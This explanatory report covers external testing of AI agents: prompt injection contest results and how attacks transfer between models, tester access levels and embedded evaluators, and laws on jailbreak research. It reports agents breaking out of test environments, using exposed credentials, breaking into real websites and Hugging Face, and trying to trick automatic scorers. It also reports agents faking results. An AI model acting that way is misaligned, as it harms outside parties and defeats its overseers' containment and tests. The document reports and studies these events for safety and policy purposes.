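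The team used language models to sort the attempts into 27 strategies. The strategies' average success rates fell in a narrow range, from 1.6% to 4.3%, and a typical attempt combined about four of them. A developer who blocked the most successful strategy would therefore stop only a small share of the attacks.

To find out which attacks worked on several models, the team reran 2,679 successful ones on all 13 models and two others. Amazon's Nova 1 Premier was vulnerable to 51% of them and Opus to 2.5%. The 44 attacks in this collection that had originally worked on Opus succeeded on the other models between 44% and 81% of the time, while none of those that had worked on Alibaba's Qwen model succeeded on Opus. Participants probably contributed to this pattern by refining attacks on easier models before trying them on harder ones. Even so, an attack that works on a rival's stronger model is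 likely to work on a developer's own model.

Ability was again a poor guide to security. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2, from the Chinese company Moonshot, both scored around 85% on a test of advanced science questions, but their failure rates were 8.5% and 4.8% respectively. Across all 13 models, the correlation between ability and failure was −0.31, with a p-value of 0.3. Thirteen models are too few to show whether a weak relationship exists. Among Anthropic's models, the more capable ones did fail less often, with rates of 0.5%, 1.0% and 1.3% from most to least capable.

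### How far do the rates apply outside the contest?

Participants knew more than a real attacker usually would. They saw the whole conversation before the attack, including which tools the agent had used, and they knew the exact action they had to cause. A real attacker would have to find out which email to target or which tools the agent had. Dziemian and colleagues therefore describe their results as an upper bound on how vulnerable agents are within a single turn.

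That is true of what the attackers knew but not of how hard they tried. Participants averaged about 585 attempts each, spread over many models and scenarios. A criminal group could spend months on one product, test its attacks on an account it controls and use a program to search for new ones, as Nasr and colleagues did. Participants also had only one chance to influence the agent in each conversation, while a real attacker could send a second email after seeing the reply to the first.

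The contest tested models without some of the protection that customers get. Gray Swan asked companies to switch off any filters they normally use, and it switched off extended reasoning for all but three models, one of which was Gemini 2.5 Pro. The ranking therefore compares models in different conditions. In later tests, 30% of the collected attacks succeeded against Kimi K2 with reasoning and 35% without it. That difference is too small to explain the gap between Gemini and Opus, though the effect may vary between models.

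The 50 most active participants made about 88% of the attempts, or some 4,800 each, while the other 414 averaged about 80. One person contributed all 63 attacks in a group of near-identical texts that worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. If that person had not taken part, several models might have looked safer.

Such repetition also affects the statistics. The team removed exact copies of an attack, but a text with one word changed still counted as a new attempt, and as a new success if it worked. Dziemian and colleagues give a 95% confidence interval of 4.68% to 4.96% for agents that use tools. A range that narrow makes sense only if every attempt is independent evidence, but 4,800 attempts by one person are not independent of each other. A second contest with the same models but different participants could produce a figure well outside that range.

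The ranking of the models is more reliable than the percentages. Most models faced 130 to 160 attackers, and those with more attackers did not fail more often. The ranking stayed largely the same throughout the contest and changed only a little when the team reran the attacks. The number of successes rose roughly in line with the number of attempts, so participants hadn't run out of working attacks when the contest ended.

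Judges scored each attack on a single run, so some successes were partly luck. Many attacks failed when the team tried them again on the same model, although at least half of those on the Claude and GPT models worked a second time. Developers should therefore run a reported attack several times before concluding that it no longer works.

Companies with models in the contest helped to design it. Anthropic proposed it, and its models had some of the lowest failure rates. Gray Swan ran the contest and wrote the paper, and participants couldn't see the models' names, so Anthropic had no obvious way to influence the attacks. Amazon also helped to design scenarios, but its models did badly. A company that knows early what a contest will measure could still train its models for it. Readers could judge this better if the organisers published who had seen each scenario and when.

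The rates are also out of date, because developers have replaced the models in both contests and the newer ones may behave differently. After the contest, the team tested the collected attacks on Gemini 3 Pro, and 16% succeeded, compared with 45% on Gemini 2.5 Pro. But the attacks were old by then, and nobody had adapted them to the new model.

CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* suggests that such comparisons can help customers choose a model for an agent. They are useful only while the models are still on sale, and customers should remember that the filters were off. CAISI notes that its own tests had found DeepSeek's models easier to hijack than leading American ones. However, Gemini came last in the contest, so an American model isn't necessarily safer.

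### Who receives the attacks?

A contest on this scale produces thousands of working attacks on commercial products, so the organisers must decide who can see them. After the prompt injection contest, Gray Swan gave each participating developer the complete data on attacks against its own models and open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. UK AISI and CAISI were to receive everything. The public got the simulated environments and 95 attacks on Qwen that had not worked on any closed model. Researchers can ask Gray Swan to test a model on the full collection of attacks.

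This keeps competitors from seeing companies' weaknesses, and some companies might refuse to take part otherwise. But it keeps some of the most useful attacks from developers. OpenAI, for example, receives the attacks on its own GPT models but not the 44 that beat Claude Opus 4.5, although attacks of that kind worked on every other model at least 44% of the time. OpenAI could learn from them before a criminal discovers something similar. Gray Swan could run such attacks on each company's models and tell it which ones succeeded, without revealing whose model they had first beaten.

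The two government institutes are well placed to spot weaknesses that several companies share, because they can see all the data. CAISI helped with the analysis methods and plans to use the data to improve its security tests and advise on later contests. CAISI doesn't mention warning developers about attacks on other companies' models.

Gray Swan also uses the attacks. It sells tests run by Shade, an automated attacker that it trains partly on techniques from its contests. Participants thus help build a commercial product for little pay. The $40,000 in prizes comes to about $4.60 per successful attack, excluding what Gray Swan and the sponsors spent on running the contest.

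Microsoft chose a more open arrangement for LLMail-Inject, a prompt injection contest that ran from December 2024 to February 2025. According to MSRC's *Announcing the winners of the Adaptive Prompt Injection Challenge (LLMail-Inject)* (2025), participants attacked specific defences, and the company wanted others to be able to use the results. Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues released the data publicly in *LLMail-Inject* (2025), so anyone who builds a defence can test it against those attacks. The decision was easier for Microsoft because it ran the contest itself and didn't have to satisfy a dozen competitors.

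### The 2026 rounds and a $300,000 bounty

Dziemian and colleagues said they would try to repeat the contest every quarter, with new scenarios and current models. Gray Swan has run it more often than that. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which introduces the company's first open-weight model, lists further rounds in the first quarter of 2026 and in April, June, July and August. The scenarios focus on harm that a user can't undo, such as leaked data, deleted files and unintended payments.

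Reflection's other tests of Beam show why fresh attacks matter. When the company planted one fixed message in the material that Beam read, the model followed it in 3.1% of 949 trials. Adding a short policy to the agent's instructions, telling it to treat such material as data, cut this to 0.3%. Shade's individual attempts seldom succeeded, but it could make up to 200 in each scenario and found a working attack in most scenarios. The scenarios were different and Shade had been trained against Claude models, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but they are consistent with the results of the tests by Nasr and colleagues.

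On 20 October 2026, Gray Swan opened its largest contest so far, IPI Black, with $300,000 in prizes from Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection. New scenarios were to appear each week until 2 November. Reflection describes the contest as a public bounty on production agent harnesses, the software that runs a model and connects it to tools in a real product. Kahn quotes Fredrikson as saying that every model on the public platform now has its safeguards in place. If those safeguards include the filters, the results should reflect the risk to customers better than the 2025 rates did.

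Testing real agents is risky because an agent under attack might break out of its simulated environment. Gray Swan says that it and outside testers try to escape from each environment before a contest, and that it monitors the agents. The company also requires a person to supervise each agent and bars anyone who ignores a misbehaving agent.

Reflection, which sponsors IPI Black and has a model in the contest, calls it the largest and most realistic AI red-teaming challenge to date, but Reflection's report gives no results from it. To support the claim, the organisers would need to publish the number of participants, the number of attempts on each product and which safeguards were switched on.

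Contests may also have trouble finding enough skilled people. The best performer on the original platform was a lawyer from Melbourne with a talent for tricking chatbots. Attacks on agents take more technical knowledge, and Fredrikson told Kahn that fewer people are now able and willing to do this work. About 15,000 people had joined the platform's online community, and he said Gray Swan had worked hard to keep that number from falling. The company has added exercises for beginners, training certificates and a route into paid testing.

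Smaller prizes, rather than a shortage of skill, may explain why participation fell from almost 2,000 people to 464 between the two 2025 contests. Total prize money fell just as steeply, and came to about $86 per participant in both contests. IPI Black offers more than seven times the prize money of the second contest, so if it attracts only a few hundred people, a shortage of skill will be the more likely cause.

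## What happens when outsiders are given privileged access?

In the 2025 contests, participants could read a model's answers and watch what it did, but they couldn't inspect its training data or the company's network. Developers grant this deeper access to a few outsiders, mostly government institutes, contractors and non-profit research groups. These testers have found weaknesses that contest participants could not have found. Deeper access also has drawbacks. In July 2026, tests with reduced safeguards let models reach real systems on the internet, and the developer being tested usually decides who gets access, what they see and how much they may publish.

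### Five levels of access

| Access | What a tester can establish | What stays uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Public product | Whether an attack works on customers today | Which layer stopped an attack that failed |
| Model or product before release | Whether it has a flaw that the developer can fix before customers meet it | Whether the released version behaves the same way |
| Reduced safeguards | What the model can do when nothing blocks it | How easily an attacker could get past the safeguards |
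| Model internals, such as weights, training data and reasoning text | Why the model behaved as it did, and whether training encouraged it | Whether the company acts on the answer |
| Company infrastructure and staff | Whether an intruder could reach the model, whether monitoring works, and whether staff follow the safety rules | Anything outside the agreed scope |

A tester may have one of these kinds of access without the others. For example, a hired hacker can have permission to break into a company's whole network but never learn how the model was trained.

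If a researcher's hostile emails to the public version of the email assistant all fail, she can't tell whether the model or the filter stopped them. If the developer switches off the filter for her, she can find out. The developer might also let her read the model's chain of thought, the intermediate text it produces before an answer. If that text describes the emails as a test, the model's good behaviour may not carry over to real mail. With the training records, she could check whether training had rewarded the model for obeying instructions like those in her emails.

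OpenAI's own test suggests that people who test only the standard product can miss much of what a closely related model can do. CyberScoop reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, a general-purpose model, completed 1.5% of a set of complex hacking requests, while GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI offers to defenders, completed 95%. Some of that gap may come from extra training rather than looser safeguards. OpenAI acknowledges that models with reduced safeguards carry additional risks, both from misuse and from the models' own unintended behaviour.

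### Testing before release

OpenAI has let outside groups test early versions of its models since GPT-4. The groups choose their own methods. For GPT-5, they examined whether the model could work on its own for long periods, deceive people, plan laboratory work and carry out cyberattacks.

Government institutes often get more than an early copy. In July 2025, CAISI tested the security of ChatGPT Agent in what OpenAI calls a new kind of collaboration. According to TMCnet's *OpenAI Deepens Security Partnerships with US CAISI and UK AISI*, CAISI's staff studied the product's architecture and attacked the product before and after release. They found two new vulnerabilities that, under certain conditions, could have let an attacker impersonate a user or reach system resources. OpenAI patched both within one business day. One attack combined ordinary software flaws with hijacking the agent, which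 supports Sinha and colleagues' case for merging the two kinds of red team.

UK AISI tested OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse. OpenAI gave the testers unreleased versions of models with some protections removed, the company's internal policies, and monitoring models whose chain of thought they could read. The two sides met every week. AISI submitted more than a dozen vulnerability reports, and OpenAI's responses ranged from changing how it enforced its policies to retraining a model.

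These accounts come from OpenAI, which had reason to publicise a successful partnership. They also concern flaws that the testers found, and a test that finds none is much harder to interpret. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how people might lose control of AI systems, says in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very difficult to know whether results hold outside the test settings. Anka Reuel, who studies evaluation at Stanford University, expects tests to become less accurate as they move from single models to whole systems and groups of agents, because each step adds sources of variation.

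### Hired attackers and borrowed models

Companies also hire outsiders to attack their networks. In 2025, SecurityWeek reported that OpenAI had engaged the security firm SpecterOps for continuous simulated attacks on its corporate, cloud and production systems. The testers look for ways to reach the company's data and models, which may not involve prompting a model.

In November 2026, OpenAI announced a similar arrangement with Cathedral Systems. The start-up had recently taken part in an Anthropic bounty programme and used other suppliers' software to get into several of Anthropic's internal systems, including some used for human resources and IT. KultureGeek's *OpenAI s'allie à d'anciens cyber-agents du DOGE pour renforcer sa sécurité* reports that Anthropic said the break-in didn't compromise users' conversations, source code or model weights.

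Cathedral's researchers are to work alongside OpenAI's teams and use OpenAI's models to look for weaknesses. ANI's *OpenAI partners with security firms to strengthen AI-powered cyber defence* describes this as part of a coming "security sprint", when engineers concentrate on finding and fixing vulnerabilities. OpenAI assigned a quarter of its product engineers to the previous sprint. A contractor can stay to check the repair, whereas a bounty hunter usually leaves after filing a report. A contractor can also start from inside the network, as a criminal would after stealing an employee's password. So far the announcement is evidence only of plans, and its praise for OpenAI's "important example" comes from Cathedral's chief executive, Gavin Kliger.

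Outsiders can also test how a company monitors its own AI agents. A staff member from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks at Anthropic attacking some of the systems that monitor and secure the agents working inside the company. In March 2026, METR announced that the staff member had found several novel vulnerabilities. Testing Anthropic's public products would not have revealed them, because customers never encounter the monitoring system.

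Some developers let outsiders use their models to test the systems they defend, such as a hospital's network or a bank's software. Anthropic does this through Project Glasswing, and TechRadar's *Traditional cyber defenses alone are no longer sufficient* compares OpenAI's efforts to it. OpenAI's programme, Daybreak, gives approved security professionals access to its advanced cyber models. The company has committed $1 billion to subsidise this access over six months and has signed up 16 large security providers as partners.

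The partners' knowledge of their customers may matter as much as the model. A model can list many possible vulnerabilities, but OpenAI points out that a report protects nobody until someone has confirmed that an attacker could exploit the weakness, developed a fix and installed it. The AI developer must also decide whom to trust with access, because attackers could use the same model to find weaknesses.

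### Tests that reached real systems

On 25 July 2026, UK AISI began a routine test in which agents had to break into three connected practice networks and retrieve a hidden piece of text. It had switched off the filters that normally block hacking requests so that it could measure what the models could do. It had given the agents a live internet connection so that they could download tools, as a human attacker would. The instructions named the networks the agents were allowed to attack and several they weren't, but didn't explain how they were allowed to use the internet.

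AISI later identified 19 events in which agents had gone beyond the test. OpenAI (2026) reports that two involved GPT-5.6 Sol and 17 involved another developer's models. Sol used a credential that another developer's agent had left exposed, and opened accounts with outside companies. It also made a server containing attack code reachable from the public internet. The code was meant for the practice network. The set-up didn't work, and OpenAI knows of no evidence that it affected anyone.

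AISI ran the machines, so it was responsible for containment. Its monitoring picked up unusual data transfers on 28 July, and staff contained the activity within about an hour. AISI told OpenAI on 3 August, six days after the discovery.

Irregular, a company that tests models for OpenAI and other developers, meant to keep its tests offline and told the models that they had no internet access, but it had mistakenly configured the environment to allow it. The name it had invented for a fictional target was also a real web address. An OpenAI model broke into the website at that address, apparently treating it as part of the exercise, and operated the site using credentials it had found. By early August, Irregular had found no damage beyond that site's own data, though its audit was continuing. It had also informed other developers about related incidents in the same environment.

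Anthropic disclosed incidents of its own. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Claude models got out of test environments meant to be sealed and entered outside organisations' systems. By early October, METR was investigating the incidents.

A human hacker who broke into a stranger's website during a bug bounty would have been far out of scope. Testers can tell a model where its scope ends, but Irregular's case shows that the model may have no way to check whether what they say is true, so the network has to enforce the boundary.

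AISI faced a harder choice about whether to give agents internet access. An agent with no connection can't reach the internet, but a test without one is less like a real attack, and it wouldn't have revealed that agents given an ordinary connection might misuse it. A compromise would be to let agents download tools from a short list of approved sites, though this would make the test somewhat less realistic. AISI's experience also supports live monitoring, since the discovery came from an alarm rather than a review after the test.

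Irregular paused its evaluations, notified those affected, added safeguards and began writing a paper on containment. AISI stopped the related tests. OpenAI promised to review how it approves giving outside testers internet access and reduced safeguards, and to set clearer expectations for isolation, monitoring, stopping a test and reporting problems. OpenAI's promised measures cover what went wrong in both cases, but as of August it had not yet carried them out.

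### Six days at OpenAI

The attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, came from OpenAI's tests. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how, in July, several models running with reduced safeguards bypassed the controls that should have isolated them from the internet. They compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure as well as Hugging Face's systems. An unreleased research model accounted for most of the activity.

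OpenAI was responsible for containing its models, and Hugging Face for securing its own systems after the intrusion. Dubach records in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that OpenAI engaged the security company CrowdStrike to check its main findings, and that Hugging Face used outside forensic specialists. Bringing in outside experts is standard after a break-in. OpenAI also let METR and Redwood study why its agents had behaved as they did, which had much less precedent.

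Two METR employees and one from Redwood spent a total of six days at OpenAI's offices for METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI had first planned for two days, then invited them back twice. It gave them about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' chains of thought, and let them talk to staff. From these they estimated that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. The most common reason in the chains of thought was to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked in order to trick it. Hugging Face could see that somebody had broken in, but only people with the transcripts could work out why.

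Greenblatt (2026), the Redwood member of the team, describes the investigation's limits in a summary of the report. Nearly all the data came from 7 to 13 July, although OpenAI has said that agents had been using unauthorised message boards since May and that the compromise of its own infrastructure continued after 13 July. The agreement excluded the quality of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach and the adequacy of its planned repairs. The investigators didn't see OpenAI's own report before it was published, so their work is not an endorsement of it.

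The investigators also couldn't run the model mainly responsible, which OpenAI had withdrawn even from its own researchers. They could read what it had done but couldn't change the instructions to see whether it behaved the same way. Without those experiments, it is hard to tell whether the test's design caused the behaviour or only made it possible.

The three investigators also had little time. If each had worked ten hours a day for all six days, they would have had about eight minutes for each transcript (3 × 6 × 600 ÷ 1,300), and some transcripts recorded long and technical work. They therefore relied heavily on OpenAI's models to read the material. One of these models, GPT-5.6 Sol, had played a small part in the attack. One automatic summary did not make clear that an agent's conduct had been malicious and deceptive. The investigators noticed, but they couldn't have checked every summary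 that closely.

The report was still useful. It opens by stating that OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions, except where noted. Readers can therefore judge what the investigators saw, which they can't do with most company reports. The Decoder reports that METR has since called for independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst incidents, with the ability to run the models involved and analyse their training data. By then, METR had documented 44 cases in which agents from major developers acted against users' intentions, broke out of tests or faked results.

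OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* announced a temporary slowdown while the company strengthened monitoring and containment. The reasons given were the attack and early signs that its next model, Astra, might be dangerously good at hacking. By November, OpenAI had extended its monitoring of advanced models across training, testing and internal use. The outside investigation didn't cover these changes, so it can't show whether they were sufficient.

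### Evaluators move in

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to host "embedded evaluators", outsiders who work inside a company with roughly the same access as an employee. Sam Altman of OpenAI made a similar pledge the same day. Amodei said evaluators should be able to publish their main findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" soon afterwards.

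People familiar with the private negotiations told Reuters, for *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, that as late as 5 October both companies wanted strict control over what evaluators published. The companies feared that evaluators would take secrets to competitors, and the proposed precautions included having employees watch the evaluators work. Anthropic replied that this didn't accurately describe all of its discussions, and that evaluators it already knew controlled their own conclusions. OpenAI denied that it wanted to approve the full text of reports.

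Anthropic announced its first substantial arrangement for outside access on 15 October. Six METR employees have desks, company hardware and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can require them to remove information in narrow categories. METR can object publicly to a removal without revealing what was removed. Other evaluators get less, and those in the lowest of three tiers do narrowly defined work and need permission to publish.

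OpenAI followed on 16 November with agreements with four organisations. The newsletter writer thezvi quotes the terms at length in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. In the table, "alignment" means whether a model behaves as its developer intends, and "reinforcement learning" is training that rewards a model for successful results.

| Evaluator and host | What it examines | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
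| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and company practices | No customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | The chemical and biological chapter of the August 2026 risk report | Needs permission to publish |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models covertly work against the company, and whether its safeguards would detect it | Can't freely publish what it learns from staff |
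| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Covers one training run |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Can't publish results on models that only OpenAI uses |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | What happens inside models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

METR can examine a wide range of practices at Anthropic, while at OpenAI it sets its own priorities but only within one training run. A broader test of OpenAI's monitoring still needs an agreement on scope. Even so, no bounty or contest provides access comparable to what OpenAI is offering. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* lists source code, training data, unreleased models and monitoring systems among the resources available, according to each assessor's needs.

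Yet most of the OpenAI arrangements are short. Apollo is sending six people for four months, and Transluce's first assessment lasts six weeks. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, says in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four groups seem to be allowed to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI answers that no standards exist yet for such work, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. That answer fairly describes a pilot, but the access falls well short of the "employee-like access" that Altman promised.

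Anthropic's version has its own limits. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs says that six people can't audit a leading AI company because they will spend most of their time keeping up with its documents. Anthropic compares embedded evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but Krell replies that banks get whole teams of examiners with decades of established practice behind them. The more important flaw in the comparison is that a bank can't choose its regulator or ask it to leave.

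### Who pays, and what may they publish?

Who pays an evaluator matters more for some findings than for others. When a contractor shows a way into a company's network, the company's engineers can repeat the attack, so it hardly matters who paid for the discovery. A conclusion that a model is safe enough is harder to check because it depends on the evaluator's judgement and on data that few other people can see. Wanting another contract could influence where the evaluator stops looking, and nobody outside would notice.

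Anthropic's first named embedded evaluator was Faculty, an AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture. Anthropic pays for the work directly, and the two companies already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators argues in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the company they assess. Anthropic seems to accept this principle, since Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that it requires evaluators to be independent, with no shares in the company and no financial dependence on it. It is hard to see how Faculty meets that requirement, however good its technical work may be.

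METR and Redwood took no payment from OpenAI for the Hugging Face investigation, but OpenAI supplied the computing, which METR valued at about $400,000 at customer prices. Free computing is a much weaker tie than a fee because METR couldn't spend it on anything else, but few non-profits could have paid for it themselves. "To a degree, the problem, as always, is money," Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC in *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026).

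An evaluator's record gives some indication of its independence. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, distinguishes between assessments that apply independent methods and those that check whether a developer's own conclusions are well supported. METR did the second kind of work on Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* found that the report didn't adequately support its conclusion, partly because a survey on the use of the model had too small a sample and poorly framed questions. Anthropic gave METR its deepest access some months later, so in this case an evaluator kept its role after publicly criticizing a developer.

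Confidentiality is harder to settle, because both sides have a reasonable case. Details of a model's architecture would help a competitor, and METR also works for Anthropic's competitors. Anthropic therefore withholds the architecture in most cases and keeps the embedded team's work from METR staff on other projects. But an evaluator may consider a fact central to the risk when the developer considers it a trade secret. The evaluator's right to object publicly to a removal helps, because readers at least learn that something is missing and how much it matters.

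OpenAI's rule about conversations is more troubling. Suppose an employee tells Apollo that a monitoring system was switched off for a week. Apollo can publish this only if it establishes the fact independently or OpenAI formally confirms it. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how this limits its conclusions. The rule protects the company from rumours, but it also lets the company block publication of claims that an investigator can't verify without its help.

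Employees may also hesitate to talk to outside evaluators. In October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this, and outsiders can't tell who is right. Either way, colleagues who saw the dismissals have a reason to be careful about what they tell evaluators.

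In October, METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, prompt publication and full disclosure of any limits on access. According to thezvi, none of the four OpenAI assessments addresses whether the company follows its own safety rules. Private interviews would matter most for that question. An evaluator can test a model without speaking to anyone, but she needs to talk to the person who gave a warning to learn whether managers overruled it before a release.

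## Which laws, contracts and company rules stand in the way?

Few testers work for an AI company or under contract with one. Most use an ordinary customer account, and its terms usually forbid the tests they want to run. The company can close the account or sue, and some tests may also break criminal law. A company can reduce this risk by promising not to take action against people who test in good faith. But these promises don't bind prosecutors, and many cover only conventional security research.

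Suppose a doctoral student pays for an AI assistant that reads email and generates images, and wants to know whether its safeguards work. The company has not invited her to test it. She means no harm and plans to report whatever she finds.

### Breaking the terms of service

The first obstacle is the contract between AI companies and their users. The terms of service require users to follow a usage policy that lists forbidden outputs, so anyone who breaches the policy also breaches the contract. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) found in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* that the terms of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Midjourney and others prohibited much of the published research on jailbreaks. A student who tests jailbreaks breaks such terms as soon as one produces a forbidden output, even if she shows it to nobody.

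A company would probably struggle to prove that a private test had cost it money, so it is unlikely to sue over the contract alone. Some companies threaten to sue anyway. Midjourney, which sells an image generator, warned users that if they deliberately infringe copyright and that costs the company money, "we're going to come find You and collect that money from You".

She is more likely to lose her account. Longpre and colleagues knew of cases where OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended accounts during public interest research, most of them at Midjourney. They withheld most of the details to protect the researchers, so nobody else can check how common suspensions were. One case is public because it happened to a member of the group, the artist Reid Southen. He had shown that Midjourney had what he and a co-author called a "visual plagiarism problem". The company banned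 him. When he opened two more accounts to finish the work, it banned those too, and it kept his subscription fees.

A ban hurts a researcher more than it hurts most customers because she may need the same account for several other projects. Longpre and colleagues report that many researchers adapt by waiting to see what happens to the first person who tries a new kind of test. Some choose milder subjects, such as text instead of images, or share their results only with close contacts. This account comes from informal conversations among people who had decided to do the research despite the risk. It may understate the problem because it leaves out anyone the rules had deterred altogether.

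The risk of suspension also influences which models researchers study. Much of the work has focused on Meta's Llama models, partly because anyone can download them and no company can suspend someone who runs them on her own computer. But results from a downloaded model don't show whether the filters around a commercial product work, and far more people use the commercial products.

### When does a jailbreak become hacking?

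The main US law against hacking is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986. It allows criminal charges and private lawsuits against people who access a computer without authorisation or exceed their authorised access. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that people exceed authorised access when they obtain information from parts of a computer that are off limits to them, but not merely by misusing information they were entitled to obtain.

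If the student uses her own account to get a rude answer, she hasn't obviously accessed anything off limits. If she hides an instruction in an email and the assistant opens another customer's mailbox, she has reached data that was off limits, and it probably won't help her that she did it in plain English. Many tests fall between these two. If she gets a model to reveal its hidden instructions, for example, she sees information the company didn't mean her to see, but she obtained it by asking a question through a service she pays for.

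Returning to a system after a ban is riskier than the original test. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), a federal appeals court found that a company broke the Act by continuing to use Facebook's computers after Facebook told it in writing to stop. A researcher who receives a similar letter can no longer say she thought she had permission.

In February 2024, OpenAI argued in court that the *New York Times*, which was suing it over copyright, had "hacked" ChatGPT to obtain its evidence. A dispute between two large companies doesn't show much about how OpenAI would treat a student, but a cautious university might still advise her to drop the project.

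The Department of Justice announced in 2022 that it would no longer bring charges under the Act for good-faith security research, according to CyberScoop. The department defines this as testing, investigating or correcting "a security flaw or vulnerability" in a way designed to avoid harm. Testing whether a prompt injection can leak email fits the definition well. Testing whether a chatbot gives women worse career advice may not, because nobody's security is at stake. The department can also withdraw the policy, and the policy doesn't prevent private lawsuits.

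British law is stricter as written. Under the Computer Misuse Act 1990, a person commits an offence if she makes a computer do something, intending to get access she knows is unauthorised. She doesn't have to defeat a security measure or even gain access. The Act as passed contained no defence for research in the public interest, so the student's position depends largely on whether the system's owner has consented.

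Directive 2013/40/EU requires EU member states to criminalise intentional access "without right" that infringes a security measure, at least in cases that are not minor, and they can pass stricter laws. The directive predates today's chatbots and doesn't settle whether a model's trained refusal is a security measure. The preamble to NIS2, a later directive on cybersecurity, recommends but does not require that governments adopt guidelines against prosecuting researchers and exempt them from civil liability. Belgium has gone further, and since 2023 its law has protected people who look for vulnerabilities without the owner's permission, provided they meet conditions such as reporting promptly and doing no more than they need to.

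The EU's AI Act requires companies with the most capable general-purpose models to describe their adversarial testing, but that testing may be "internal and/or external", so a company can comply without giving outside researchers access.

### The copyright exemption that failed

Section 1201 of the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act forbids circumventing technological measures that control access to copyrighted works, such as the encryption on a DVD. Copyright also covers software, so the rule once worried people who tested ordinary programs for security flaws. Security researchers already have an exemption. The Librarian of Congress can grant exemptions every three years on the advice of the Register of Copyrights, who heads the Copyright Office.

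In the 2024 round, supporters of AI research asked for another exemption because they feared that the existing one didn't cover tests for bias and other failures outside security. The supporters included HackerOne, a group of academics and the Hacking Policy Council, which campaigns for legal protection for researchers. Senator Mark Warner and officials at the Department of Justice wrote to stress the value of such research. The opponents included an association of app developers and the bodies that license copy protection for DVDs and Blu-ray discs. The licensing bodies worried that an exemption for AI might extend to any disc player with AI in it.

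In the U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024), the Register of Copyrights, Shira Perlmutter, recommended refusing the exemption. She acknowledged the benefits of the research and thought it would probably count as fair use. But she concluded that section 1201 wasn't what prevented it, because the companies controlled their own services and could exclude anyone they liked, whatever copyright law allowed. According to Levy's *Copyright Office Rejects Hacking Exemption for AI Bias Research*, the Library of Congress accepted her advice.

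Her reasoning matters more to testers than the refusal. The supporters had named three kinds of barrier that a tester might have to circumvent:

- **Accounts.** A password is a classic access control, so a tester who hacks a login system may violate section 1201. Most district courts have held that a person who signs in with valid details doesn't, even if she lacks permission to use them. By that reasoning, Southen's extra accounts broke Midjourney's rules but not section 1201.
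- **Rate limits.** These cap how many requests a customer can send in a given time. A tester who slows down is complying with the limit, and OpenAI's own documentation explains how to do so.
- **Safeguards.** A password system stays closed until somebody enters the right information. A chatbot's filters and training let through a nearly unlimited variety of prompts and stop only some. The system also handles a jailbreak like any other prompt, so the Office doubted that the tester had bypassed an access control at all.

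The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office* welcomed this part of the decision, because the Hacking Policy Council had asked the Office to confirm that common research techniques don't violate section 1201. Its description of the decision is fair. The Register even argued that an exemption could backfire by implying that any research it left out was illegal.

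A court could still disagree with the Office, whose conclusions rested on what it called a thin record. The conclusions also apply only to services that a company runs on its own computers, not to AI inside a car or a household robot. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration, which advises the Office on exemptions, disagreed on one point. It thought a tester would violate section 1201 by using a jailbreak to extract hidden instructions that a model had been trained to keep secret, and it supported an exemption for that reason. A tester who looks for leaked instructions should therefore be more careful than one who tries to make a model produce an insult, or should work under a programme in which the company asks for such leaks, such as OpenAI's safety bounty.

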